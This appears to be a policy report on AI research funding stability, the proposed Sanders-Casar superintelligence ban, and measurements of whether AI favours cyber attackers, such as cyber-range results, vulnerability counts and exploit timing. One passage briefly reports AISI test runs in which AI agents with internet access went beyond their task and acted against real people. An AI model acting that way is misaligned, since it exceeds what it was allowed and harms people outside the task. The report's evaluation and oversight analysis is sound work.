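A budget cut that follows a change in forecasts would probably last longer than a month's delay and do more damage, though an agency could announce it in advance and give people time to find other work. The US cuts of 2025 were closer to the worst case in both severity and notice. The NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) canceled thousands of grants partway through, with little warning. Patel and colleagues (2025), in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, found that 383 of about 11,000 NIH-funded clinical trials lost their grants. More than 74,000 people had enrolled in those 383 trials. Granted AI, a company that sells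 grant-writing software, points out that researchers plan for the chance that a grant won't be renewed, but not for its cancellation partway through.

Career data like Tham's will take years to collect for these cuts, but the cuts already clearly show that politics threatens steady funding more than forecasting does. The administration canceled those grants for reasons other than a new view of when a technology would arrive. Requiring officials to ignore AI timelines therefore won't protect a program from cuts after an election.

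### The budget that doubled

Increasing research funding too fast also causes problems. Congress raised the NIH budget from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003 and then nearly froze it. *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2008) reports that by 2007 inflation had left the budget 6.6 percent below its 2004 level. US biomedical publications rose steadily through the boom years, much as they had before, with no surge.

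The damage came after the boom, when the NIH cut the number of new awards by 20 percent between 2003 and 2006. Researchers who feared for their labs sent in more proposals, and by 2007 they were submitting roughly two for every award. During the boom, labs had also hired many postdoctoral researchers on temporary contracts. According to *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, most of the increase in postdocs came from people with foreign doctorates, and permanent faculty posts did not grow to match. The imbalance lasted more than a decade. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding* reports about 60,000 applicants in the five years to 2003 and nearly 90,000 in the five years to 2015, with about 27,500 winners in each period, so an applicant's chance of winning an award fell from about 46 to 31 percent.

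Freeman and Van Reenen point to adjustment costs, the extra expense of changing size quickly. An agency that expands twice as fast pays more than twice the adjustment cost, because it has to compete for scarce people and equipment. If the cost grows with the square of the change, as is commonly assumed, raising an annual budget by 10 units in one year has an adjustment cost of 10², or 100. Spreading the increase over five yearly steps of 2 units reduces the total to 5 × 2², or 20.

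However, raising funding in steps gives the program less money in the early years. A single jump provides all 10 extra units from the first year, while steps provide 2, then 4, 6, 8 and 10, which is 20 fewer units over five years. The steps save 80 in adjustment costs, so they are better only if each unit of funding brings less than 4 in benefits. Freeman and Van Reenen accept that a sharp increase is sometimes right. In AI, the most likely candidate is research on evaluation and safeguards, which could be worth far more this year than in five years if the people who expect AGI soon are correct. A government can make an exception for this research while generally keeping innovation funding steady.

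The NIH doubled its budget only once, so nobody can say how much science a gradual increase would have produced. Sampat (2023), in *Doubling Down*, calls the effects of the doubling mixed and wants any future increase to include experiments and evaluation, so that there is more evidence for the next decision.

### How far this carries over to AI

AI research has stopped and started before, partly because it fell short of forecasts. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that the field had not delivered what it promised, and support shrank to a few universities. The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, cut back on AI around the same time. In 1983, after Japan announced an ambitious computing program, Britain started the £350 million Alvey Programme and DARPA began Strategic Computing, which spent about $1 billion over a decade. DARPA then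 cut the program's AI funding deeply in the late 1980s, just as the private market for specialized AI computers collapsed.

Geoffrey Hinton, who had trained in Edinburgh, could not find funding in Britain in the late 1970s and left for the United States. He later moved to Canada, where a public-private institute called CIFAR supported research on neural networks when few others would. Almost all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks. This story supports steady funding, but people tell it because the research succeeded, and most unfashionable programs stay unfashionable. Lighthill's criticism of the AI methods of 1973 may also have been right, in which case more money for them would have been wasted.

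The biomedical results carry over imperfectly because AI researchers have different alternatives. A biologist who loses an NIH grant has few other places to go, but an AI researcher who loses public funding can often leave the university for a better-paid company job and stay in the field. An interruption in public funding should therefore slow AI as a whole less than it would slow medicine. Work that companies have little reason to do, such as independent tests of their own models, would suffer more, and a government that lets its evaluators go will struggle to hire them back at public salaries. Interruptions also waste money spent on computing facilities, a cost that biology mostly avoids, because chips become outdated within a few years whether or not anyone uses them. These are inferences from how AI labs hire and buy, since the payroll data cover only biomedicine.

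### Public budgets and private money

The steadiness of a country's funding depends heavily on how its legislature budgets. US agencies generally get their money one year at a time. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* notes that they have to spend it within the year and that last-minute bargaining makes the amounts hard to predict. For fiscal 2026, the White House asked Congress to cut the NSF, which pays for much of the country's university computer science, from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, while keeping its AI research funding level. Congress refused and in January 2026 gave the agency about $8.75 billion. The proposed cut would still have hurt AI research, which recruits from the mathematics and statistics departments that stood to lose funding.

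Britain and the European Union plan further ahead. The UK's 2025 spending review set aside £86 billion for research and development over the four years from April 2026, and £2 billion for the government's AI plan. The EU funds research in seven-year programs. The European Commission puts about €1 billion a year into AI. The current program ends in 2027, and the Commission has proposed €175 billion for all research from 2028 to 2034.

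Evaluation and defensive research get far less. The UK's AI Security Institute, which Bullock cited as well funded compared with its US counterpart, has about £66 million a year. Its Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to study how to keep AI systems under control, started in 2025 with £15 million. The Commission's 2025 tender for outside help with AI safety evaluations was worth about €9 million.

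Private investment is much larger than all of this, but it depends on markets. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy US share index, fell 5.5 percent on November 5, 2026, to about 12 percent below its October record. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed the fall to worries about financing and returns on AI spending. Investment doesn't drop as soon as share prices do, because a company will usually finish a half-built data center, but lower share prices make the next one harder to finance. A public agency with a stable budget can keep its researchers through such a period and may find it easier to hire.

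### Do conditional rules frighten investors?

Reuters also attributed the sell-off to concern that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections might slow data center construction. Investors were reacting to rules that nobody had passed. If contingent safety measures also deter investors before they take effect, they could undo part of what a government's grants pay for.

In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied a case in which legal risk suppressed innovation. Around 1990, jaw implants made by a small company called Vitek failed in large numbers. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic. The plastic in an implant cost very little, and several big chemical companies decided that the sales weren't worth the risk of a lawsuit and stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. Galasso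 and Luo found that patenting of implants fell by about a third relative to other medical devices. Patenting of the plastics did not fall noticeably.

In the implant case, the lawsuits hurt companies they weren't aimed at, because those companies' suppliers withdrew. Something similar could happen in AI if a law made developers liable for whatever their customers build. For example, a large developer might stop serving small medical startups long before it cut its own research. But the implant liability came suddenly, from courts, and had no upper limit, which makes it a different sort of risk from a contingent measure that a government publishes in advance.

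Whether it is a smaller one depends on what the government publishes. In an invented example, a company is deciding whether to spend 100 on a data center that will earn 130 if no new rule arrives and 80 if one does. With a 30 percent chance of a rule, building now makes an average profit of 15. If the company waits a year to find out, it builds only if no rule arrives, and its average profit is 0.7 × 30, or 21. The option value of waiting is therefore 6, and the company will wait unless the delay costs more than that.

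Publishing the trigger should help, because everyone can then see how far away it is. If that lowers the chance of a rule to 5 percent, the gain from waiting falls from 6 to 1. But at the growth rate in the earlier lead-time example, a capability grows from a tenth of a threshold to the full threshold in about 16 months, so someone building for a decade has little reason to feel reassured by a distant trigger.

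Publishing the content of the rule does more to prevent delay. If the company learns that the center would still earn 110 under the worst rule, it makes money either way and has no reason to wait. Investors can accept not knowing when a measure will start if they know roughly what it will cost them.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that rigid rules are unlikely to work when technology moves this fast (CNAS 2026). It prefers a flexible framework that gives companies financial reasons to care about safety. Flexibility helps regulators keep up, but companies will find it harder to plan around a rule that officials can rewrite at any time. A legislature could cap what a measure may require and let regulators adjust the technical details within that cap.

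### Funding that shortens the warning

A harder problem with steady funding is that it could speed up AI progress, so that dangerous capabilities arrive sooner and every contingent measure has less time to take effect. In the lead-time example, if extra research shortened the doubling time from 4.7 months to 4, the 14-month measure would arrive about two months late. A government whose funding speeds up AI will therefore have less warning unless it also adjusts its triggers.

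The size of the effect depends on how much AI progress comes from public funding. Suppose public funding makes up 2 percent of spending on AI development and progress is proportional to spending. Adding it to the private total speeds AI up by about 2 percent, which takes roughly eight days off a 14-month warning. On these assumptions, most governments could ignore the objection. But public research could speed AI up by more than its share of spending if it produces ideas that companies then scale up with their own money. Neural networks are an uncomfortable example, because their success justifies Canada's patience in funding them but also brought today's risks forward.

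Tying public funding to forecasts could reinforce a feedback loop. Sarma and colleagues observe that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may bring the predicted event closer. If a government spent more each time the expected date moved earlier, it would add to that effect. Keeping the budget independent of forecasts avoids this.

One reply is to fund protection before capability. Winter and Bullock say that making AI safer doesn't have to slow it down, and that some policies reduce risk with no real effect on innovation. Two other RAND papers take related positions. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that even a modest advantage in withstanding AI accidents could compound into a decisive competitive edge. If so, funding resilience would also improve competitiveness. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing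 Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster and keeping its long-term options open as AI advances, rather than racing to advanced AI or restricting its pace.

Steady funding works only if the money helps defenders more than it helps attackers or speeds up development. Screening orders for synthetic DNA and building backup systems for a power grid probably meet that condition. Software that finds security flaws may not, because attackers can use it too. Evaluation can also speed up development, because a good test of a capability gives developers a target to train toward. This is one reason benchmarks stop being useful so quickly. A government should check each project against this condition instead of trusting the label "defensive". It also has to get the results into use, since a better way to repair software doesn't protect hospitals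 that keep running the old version.

Another reply is to keep total innovation funding steady but let evidence trigger changes in how it is divided. If tests showed models getting close to a dangerous biological capability, for instance, more of next year's grants would go to screening and vaccines and fewer to making models stronger.

An agency that abruptly moves money from one field to another can cause labs to lose staff even if its total budget stays level. The labs in Tham's NIH study lost their staff because their own grants lapsed, whatever was happening to the overall NIH budget. Redirection is safe only if researchers can switch subjects or the change is gradual. To make it gradual, an agency can let existing grants run to their end and redirect only the new ones. Freeman and Van Reenen also suggest adding a small payment to each grant, which universities would save to support researchers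 when funding levels off. But if the danger is two years away and a typical grant lasts five, waiting for grants to expire is too slow, and the agency will need new money.

Neither reply does much to address private spending, which drives most of the acceleration. That spending could shorten a government's warning time even if all public funding went to defense.

### The case for making development wait

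Some people conclude that AI development itself should be conditional. The most far-reaching US proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced AI. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition is much wider than the usual one because it includes AI that only matches human abilities, so the ban could begin at about the point that RAND calls AGI.

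The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing advanced systems and get approval before releasing them, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty."

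This reverses the usual order of a contingent measure, because development stops first and resumes when the government is ready. Developers have to wait for regulators, which largely removes the lead-time problem. Sanders had already tried a version of this in March 2026, with a bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) to stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. In both cases, restarting depends on what the government has done, so a slow government could delay it for years. A regulator with no staff and no deadline would extend the pause even if nobody had decided that AI was still too dangerous.

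The permanent ban does depend on capabilities. It covers any system with a "precursor characteristic", a trait that could lead to superintelligence, such as deceiving humans, modifying its own functions, helping people design weapons of mass destruction or automating AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that current systems already qualify. One such trait is enough to bring a system under the ban, and the sponsors' press release said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill would forbid funding such a system, as well as building, possessing or deploying it, and its criminal penalties extend to reckless violations. A funder of research on automated science would therefore need legal advice before committing money.

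Opinion on the bill doesn't split neatly between the AI industry and its critics. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), which also said it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and describes AI as a race with China. Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, wants an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, even one of several years, but opposes the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) because its ban is permanent and the United States would be acting alone.

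A pause is justified if several conditions hold at once. The danger has to be severe and close, and most of the harm has to come before an ordinary response could work, as with the engineered pandemic in the earlier example. The government has to use the time well. Other countries have to stop too, or be far enough behind that they wouldn't take the lead during the pause. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on such agreements, but the domestic pause would not depend on them.

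The evidence on interrupted funding also counts against a pause, but less than it first appears to. If AI researchers behave like the biomedical staff in Tham's data, some would leave the country and not come back. But the government would have stopped their work on purpose, and a supporter of the bill might consider a smaller AI workforce a benefit. The loss would be serious if the same people were needed to make AI safe. A pause that still funded evaluation and safety research would keep more of these researchers, provided the law let them work with models advanced enough to be worth studying.

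In November 2026 Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. This goes further than the request from AI company employees, who asked only that the government be able to slow such research. The bill would leave most AI development alone and target the process most likely to shorten everyone's warning time. It would be difficult to apply because companies have already gradually begun to use AI this way. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. Legislators would need to decide how much of that help is too much, and regulators would need to see inside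 the companies to measure it. The September bill forbids systems that "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research but doesn't define recursive self-improvement.

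## What would show that AI has tilted cybersecurity toward attackers?

Evaluators now have plenty of evidence of what AI systems can do in cybersecurity. Sarma and colleagues also want governments to weigh evidence about the balance between attackers and defenders. That evidence comes later, from repair records and incident reports, and is much easier to misread.

### From a hacking score to actual harm

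A model's score on a hacking test measures how well it attacks. The harm also depends on who can use the model, what they attack, whether anyone has fixed the flaw and how quickly the victim recovers. Suppose a model finds a flaw in the software that schedules a hospital's operations. If the vendor found it first and the hospital has installed the fix, the attacker gains nothing. If the hospital hasn't installed it but has working backups, the attack may disrupt it for a day. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response company Mandiant, describes ransomware groups that attacked backups in 2025 so that victims had to either pay or rebuild (Kutscher, 2026).

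Attackers and defenders also have different advantages, and AI doesn't shift them all in the same direction. Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, listed such asymmetries in 2025. Some familiar ones favor attackers, who need only one way in while defenders have to cover them all. A failed attempt does an attacker little harm, so a tool that makes attempts easier is useful even if it usually fails, but a defender who rushes out a faulty repair can take down their own systems. Other asymmetries favor defenders. A software company can search its own source code before release, and a single repair can protect every customer. An intruder usually has to complete several steps unnoticed, and the defender only has to catch one of them.

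AI will probably widen the security gap between organizations. A bank with a large security team can run a frontier model over its own code every night and fix the vulnerabilities it finds. A small clinic may depend on software that its vendor stopped patching years ago, and on one technician who has other duties. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that cost, distribution and a lack of capacity can delay or prevent the adoption of existing fixes. The balance could therefore move toward defenders at the bank and toward attackers at the clinic in the same year, and a national average might show no change.

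### Tests on simulated networks

Test results usually appear first. Evaluators build a simulated network, called a cyber range, and test whether a model can break into it without help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a range called The Last Ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes it as a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second range in 3 of 10.

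Nobody was defending the test networks, and the tests did not penalize models for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. From its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended businesses once it had access to their networks.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder test, Zero Energy, which imitates a company that does sensitive research. It has stronger security controls, and AISI planted no route into it. The two OpenAI models in the title took control of the research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, an attacker could try a hundred companies for less than $17,000.

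Most of the caveats Zorz lists suggest that real companies would be harder to attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The range had automated protection but no security team, and one standard Windows defense was off because it worked badly with the simulation. The network was small and used none of the cloud services that most companies rely on. A mistake in its setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But some caveats suggest the opposite, since a bigger budget, better tools or a person steering the model could improve the results. AISI didn't measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker.

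*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, adds results on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is therefore not limited to one simulated network, though neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult class. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, concludes that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organizations.

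### How quickly the scores rise

AISI also measures how fast models improve. It rates a set of short, self-contained hacking tasks by how long a human expert would need to complete each one. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it would succeed 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, the figure used in the lead-time table above. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend. These revisions matter for triggers because a measure that takes 14 months would have to start at 30 percent of the dangerous level if capability doubled every eight months, but at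 13 percent if it doubled every 4.7 months.

The estimate doesn't depend much on any one model. Leaving out a single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's results for software engineering imply 4.2. But only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task, because without the limit success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. The next large jump might therefore not show up on this measure. The tasks also cover only some of the skills that a real attack needs.

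Testing can also stop. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a small number of runs in which AI agents with internet access went beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI reported the incident in August 2026, paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the end of September. A trigger that depended on the paused tests could not have taken effect during the pause.

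### More flaws found than fixed

Once people use a model to search software for flaws, the results show up in public records. A newly published flaw normally gets a number in an international catalogue called CVE. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck, a security company, had counted 100,222 for 2026 by November 13. A rival count was 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI searches.

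Another cause, according to the public scoreboard Zero Day Clock, is that the catalogue has allowed more organizations to issue numbers, which produces more records even if nobody searches harder. The scoreboard listed 57,883 records in the first eight months of 2026, so about 40,000 must have followed in the next two and a half months. That is more than twice the earlier monthly rate, which a gradual change in who may issue numbers seems unlikely to explain.

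A high count of recorded software flaws isn't necessarily bad. The flaws existed before anyone recorded them, and finding them helps defenders as long as someone then fixes them.

Project Glasswing gives some evidence on how many of the flaws found with AI get fixed. Anthropic began the project on April 7, 2026, giving companies and open-source projects access to Mythos so that they could find flaws in critical software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of them. A VulnCheck review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had counted 202 fixes in early September. Over the next two months, Anthropic added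 nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes.

The repair rate depends heavily on the denominator. The 217 fixes are 0.6 percent of the 37,966 findings cited in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) explains that these are candidates generated by the model, and that outside reviewers had checked only 6,376 of them. Maintainers can only fix flaws they know about, and the fixes are 4 percent of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

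The 4 percent figure may be out of date. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), from November 30, gives 629 confirmed repairs for the same number of reported flaws, or 12 percent. Maintainers may have repaired more flaws in the four weeks between the two counts, or the counts may have used different methods. The ledger also leaves out repairs that Glasswing's partners make to their own products. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) names Microsoft and Cisco as two such partners, and their repairs may protect more people than the ones in the ledger.

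Still, the backlog is real, and AI has created some of that work for maintainers. VulnCheck found 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had to read and reject 19 of 34 published reports. Experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* also regard repair as the bottleneck.

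Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the time between reporting a flaw and publishing it from 90 days to 30 for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers with similar models are likely to find the same flaws, because users then learn of the danger sooner. But if a maintainer can't meet the deadline, attackers learn where to look before there is a fix, which could happen often because thousands of reports are already waiting.

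### How soon attackers strike

Mandiant tracks the time to exploit, the number of days between the release of a patch for a software flaw and the first known attack on that flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives an average of 63 days for 2018. Kutscher puts the 2025 average at about −7 days. A negative number means that the attack came before the patch.

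The average can be −7 days even if attackers beat the repair in only half of cases. For example, they might exploit one flaw 30 days before its repair and another 16 days after, which gives users of the second product about two weeks to protect themselves. The average also includes only flaws that investigators know were exploited, so a flaw that a spy has secretly used for years doesn't count until someone discovers it.

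Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, even though the average had fallen from 63 to −7. Attackers did use AI, for example in malware that queried a language model to avoid detection, but most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organizational failures. A further fall in 2026 would not by itself show that AI was the cause, because the average was already falling.

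For flaws that are already public, the time from disclosure to attack is more informative. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes the figure in its title from data collected by Rapid7, a security company. In November 2026 VulnCheck published a large batch of flaws in OpenEMR, free medical-records software used by an estimated 100,000 medical providers, and set up decoy copies to see who would attack. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers were exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours. Over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks, all from 12 internet addresses. The account doesn't show that the attackers used AI, but a clinic that installs updates once a month would have been too late.

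### The share of flaws that attackers use

VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, and that this share has stayed stable while the total doubled. The estimate shows that most of the newly discovered flaws haven't led to attacks, and people cite it as reassurance. But security teams have to deal with the number of exploited flaws, which at 1.4 percent would have risen from roughly 670 in 2025 to 1,400 by mid-November 2026.

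The true increase may be smaller. Zero Day Clock found 674 newly listed exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, a pace that would give about 880 by mid-November. It does not divide exploited flaws by recorded ones, because the rules for issuing numbers affect only the count of recorded flaws. Attackers have had only a few weeks to use the flaws published this autumn, so the share for 2026 will probably rise as investigators catch up.

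Official lists are also incomplete. When Baines wrote, the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities included none of the OpenEMR flaws, despite the thousand attacks. If the government had relied on its catalogue to trigger safety measures, it would have missed those attacks.

Attackers don't seem especially drawn to flaws found by AI so far. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, quotes a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was, for now, helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them. VulnCheck later found that attackers had used two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. The general exploitation rate would imply about six, but with numbers this small the difference could be chance. These figures also can't include flaws that criminals find with AI and keep secret.

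### Losses, and the Binance theft

Governments ultimately care about losses, but these are the hardest to measure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, based on complaints from people and companies that chose to report them. If AI raised worldwide losses by a tenth, the extra $50 billion would be too small to detect given the width of that range. A count made the same way every year, like the FBI's, shows change better, although it would also rise if more victims reported their losses.

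Even when the size of a loss is known, AI's part in it may be unclear. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, more than a third of all the losses the FBI recorded for 2024. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism, Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in the Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance, that it was the only new element in the attack, and that the other steps needed no AI.

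To say what AI contributed, investigators would need to know whether the thieves could have succeeded without that tool. The thieves had spent months preparing and might have found another way in. They may also have used AI to write messages or prepare for the interviews, which would leave little trace in Binance's systems. One analyst could reasonably attribute all $6.3 billion to AI and another none of it. If the AI that mattered was a weak point in the victim's defenses, a model's score on hacking tests would not have predicted the theft.

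### Attempts, success and damage

Anterola and colleagues propose a way to combine these measurements. The expected harm from one kind of attack in a year is

N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the average damage when it does. AI's contribution is the harm with AI minus the harm without it,

(N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀),

added up over every kind of attack. Here 1 marks the values with AI and 0 the values without.

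Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year without AI, 10 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million. AI then raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 12 percent, so there are 180 successful attacks instead of 100. Defenders also use AI to detect intrusions faster and restore systems sooner, which cuts the average damage per successful attack to $550,000. Total harm is now 180 × $550,000, or $99 million, slightly less than before even though the number of successful attacks has risen 80 percent.

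That average can hide a bad result for weaker organizations. Suppose half of the attempts target well-equipped companies and half target small clinics, and only the companies can afford the new defenses. Each group suffers 90 successful attacks. If the companies' damage falls to $100,000 per attack, they lose $9 million in total, down from $50 million. The clinics still lose $1 million per attack, so their total rises from $50 million to $90 million. A government that looked only at the combined loss, still $99 million, would conclude that AI had helped defenders a little and miss that clinics were losing 80 percent more.

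Anterola and colleagues' main estimate is that a model with the abilities of Mythos Preview that anyone could use over the internet would add $67.9 billion a year to the harm from cyberattacks. The largest item, at $19.2 billion, is phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up passwords. They assume 80 million phishing attempts a year without AI, 20 percent more with it, a 12 percent success rate for the extra attempts and $10,000 of damage per successful attempt.

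Anterola and colleagues set most of these inputs themselves to illustrate the method, and they warn against using them to decide on a release. They chose the number of attempts and the damage for ten kinds of attack so that the baseline added up to $500 billion. If the true baseline is $100 billion, the estimate falls to $13.6 billion, and if it is $1 trillion, the estimate rises to $135.8 billion. For break-ins to company networks, they use a 60 percent success rate from AISI's cyber range, where nobody was defending. They also take success rates for each step of an attack from a scenario by Barrett and colleagues (2025) about ransomware at small and medium-sized companies, and multiplying these gives 8.4 percent. They acknowledge the sevenfold gap but do not resolve it.

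Some assumptions lower the result. The phishing calculation applies AI's higher success rate only to the extra attempts. If the existing 80 million attempts also succeeded 12 percent of the time instead of 10, phishing alone would add $35.2 billion. Other assumptions raise the result, most of all the assumption that defenders gain nothing from AI. If defensive AI prevented half of the added harm from the simplest attacks, the total would fall to $43.1 billion.

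The estimate also depends little on the hacking tests. It would still be $49.9 billion for a model that never finishes The Last Ones, because most of the money comes from phishing and other simple crimes that don't require breaking into a network step by step. On these assumptions, a government that monitored only the most advanced attacks would miss most of the problem.

Anterola and colleagues make one strong claim, that unrestricted access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. Their total would have to be almost 70 times too high for that to be wrong, so the claim can withstand large errors in the inputs. But it excludes any benefits to defenders, and the paper doesn't estimate those benefits. If AI helps defenders across the board as much as it helps attackers, the net effect could be zero or better. The method is useful mainly because it shows which numbers a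 government would need to collect.

### What a head start is worth

A developer can give defenders a new model before everyone else, as Anthropic did with Glasswing. Todd writes that Anthropic reorganized its programs into three tiers in October 2026 so that more defenders could take part. Anterola and colleagues estimate that restricting the same model to vetted customers would cut the added harm from $67.9 billion to $0.32 billion, though they had to guess how many criminals would get through the vetting.

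The head start ends, at the latest, when someone releases a model of similar ability with open weights, which anyone can download and run. The developer can't monitor the copies or take them back, and users can remove the safeguards. AISI found that the best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. For open models from the first nine months of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

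Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026. If open models lag by four to seven months, one of similar ability would have been due between August and November. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump those two made, so defenders may have had more time. They could also have had less, since criminals can steal a model or pose as legitimate customers.

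Whether four to seven months is enough depends on how quickly users install repairs. Suppose a vendor repairs a flaw at once and half of the remaining unprotected machines install the repair every two months. After four months a quarter are still exposed, and after seven months about 9 percent. If half install it every six months instead, as might happen at an organization with few staff, 63 percent are exposed after four months and 45 percent after seven. The head start therefore protects the first group fairly well but the second much less. Restricting access for longer would help the slower group only until an open model catches up. After that, the only way to protect them is to speed up repairs.

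Vendors rarely fix flaws immediately. If they take the full 30 days that Anthropic will allow for serious flaws, users have three to six months of the head start left, but the Glasswing ledger suggests that many open-source maintainers need longer than that. Funding maintainers would lengthen the useful part of the head start without any new limit on AI.

### Readings that would justify a change

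None of these measurements is good enough to use alone, but some combinations would be convincing. The table lists what each would have to show.

| Measurement | Supports tightening | Supports relaxing |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on simulated networks | Models break into ranges where people and AI are actively defending | New models keep failing once defenders respond |
| Repairs | Serious flaws accumulate faster than maintainers fix them, in commercial products too | Repairs keep up with reports for a year or so |
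| Time to first attack | Attackers reach a published flaw before most users have installed the repair | Most users install the repair first |
| Exploited flaws | The number rises, especially in old software and small organizations | The number falls while detection stays as good |
| Losses | A consistent yearly count rises, and investigators trace part of the rise to AI | The count is steady or falling, for small organizations as well |
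| Lag of open-weight models | Shorter than the time users need to install repairs | Comfortably longer |

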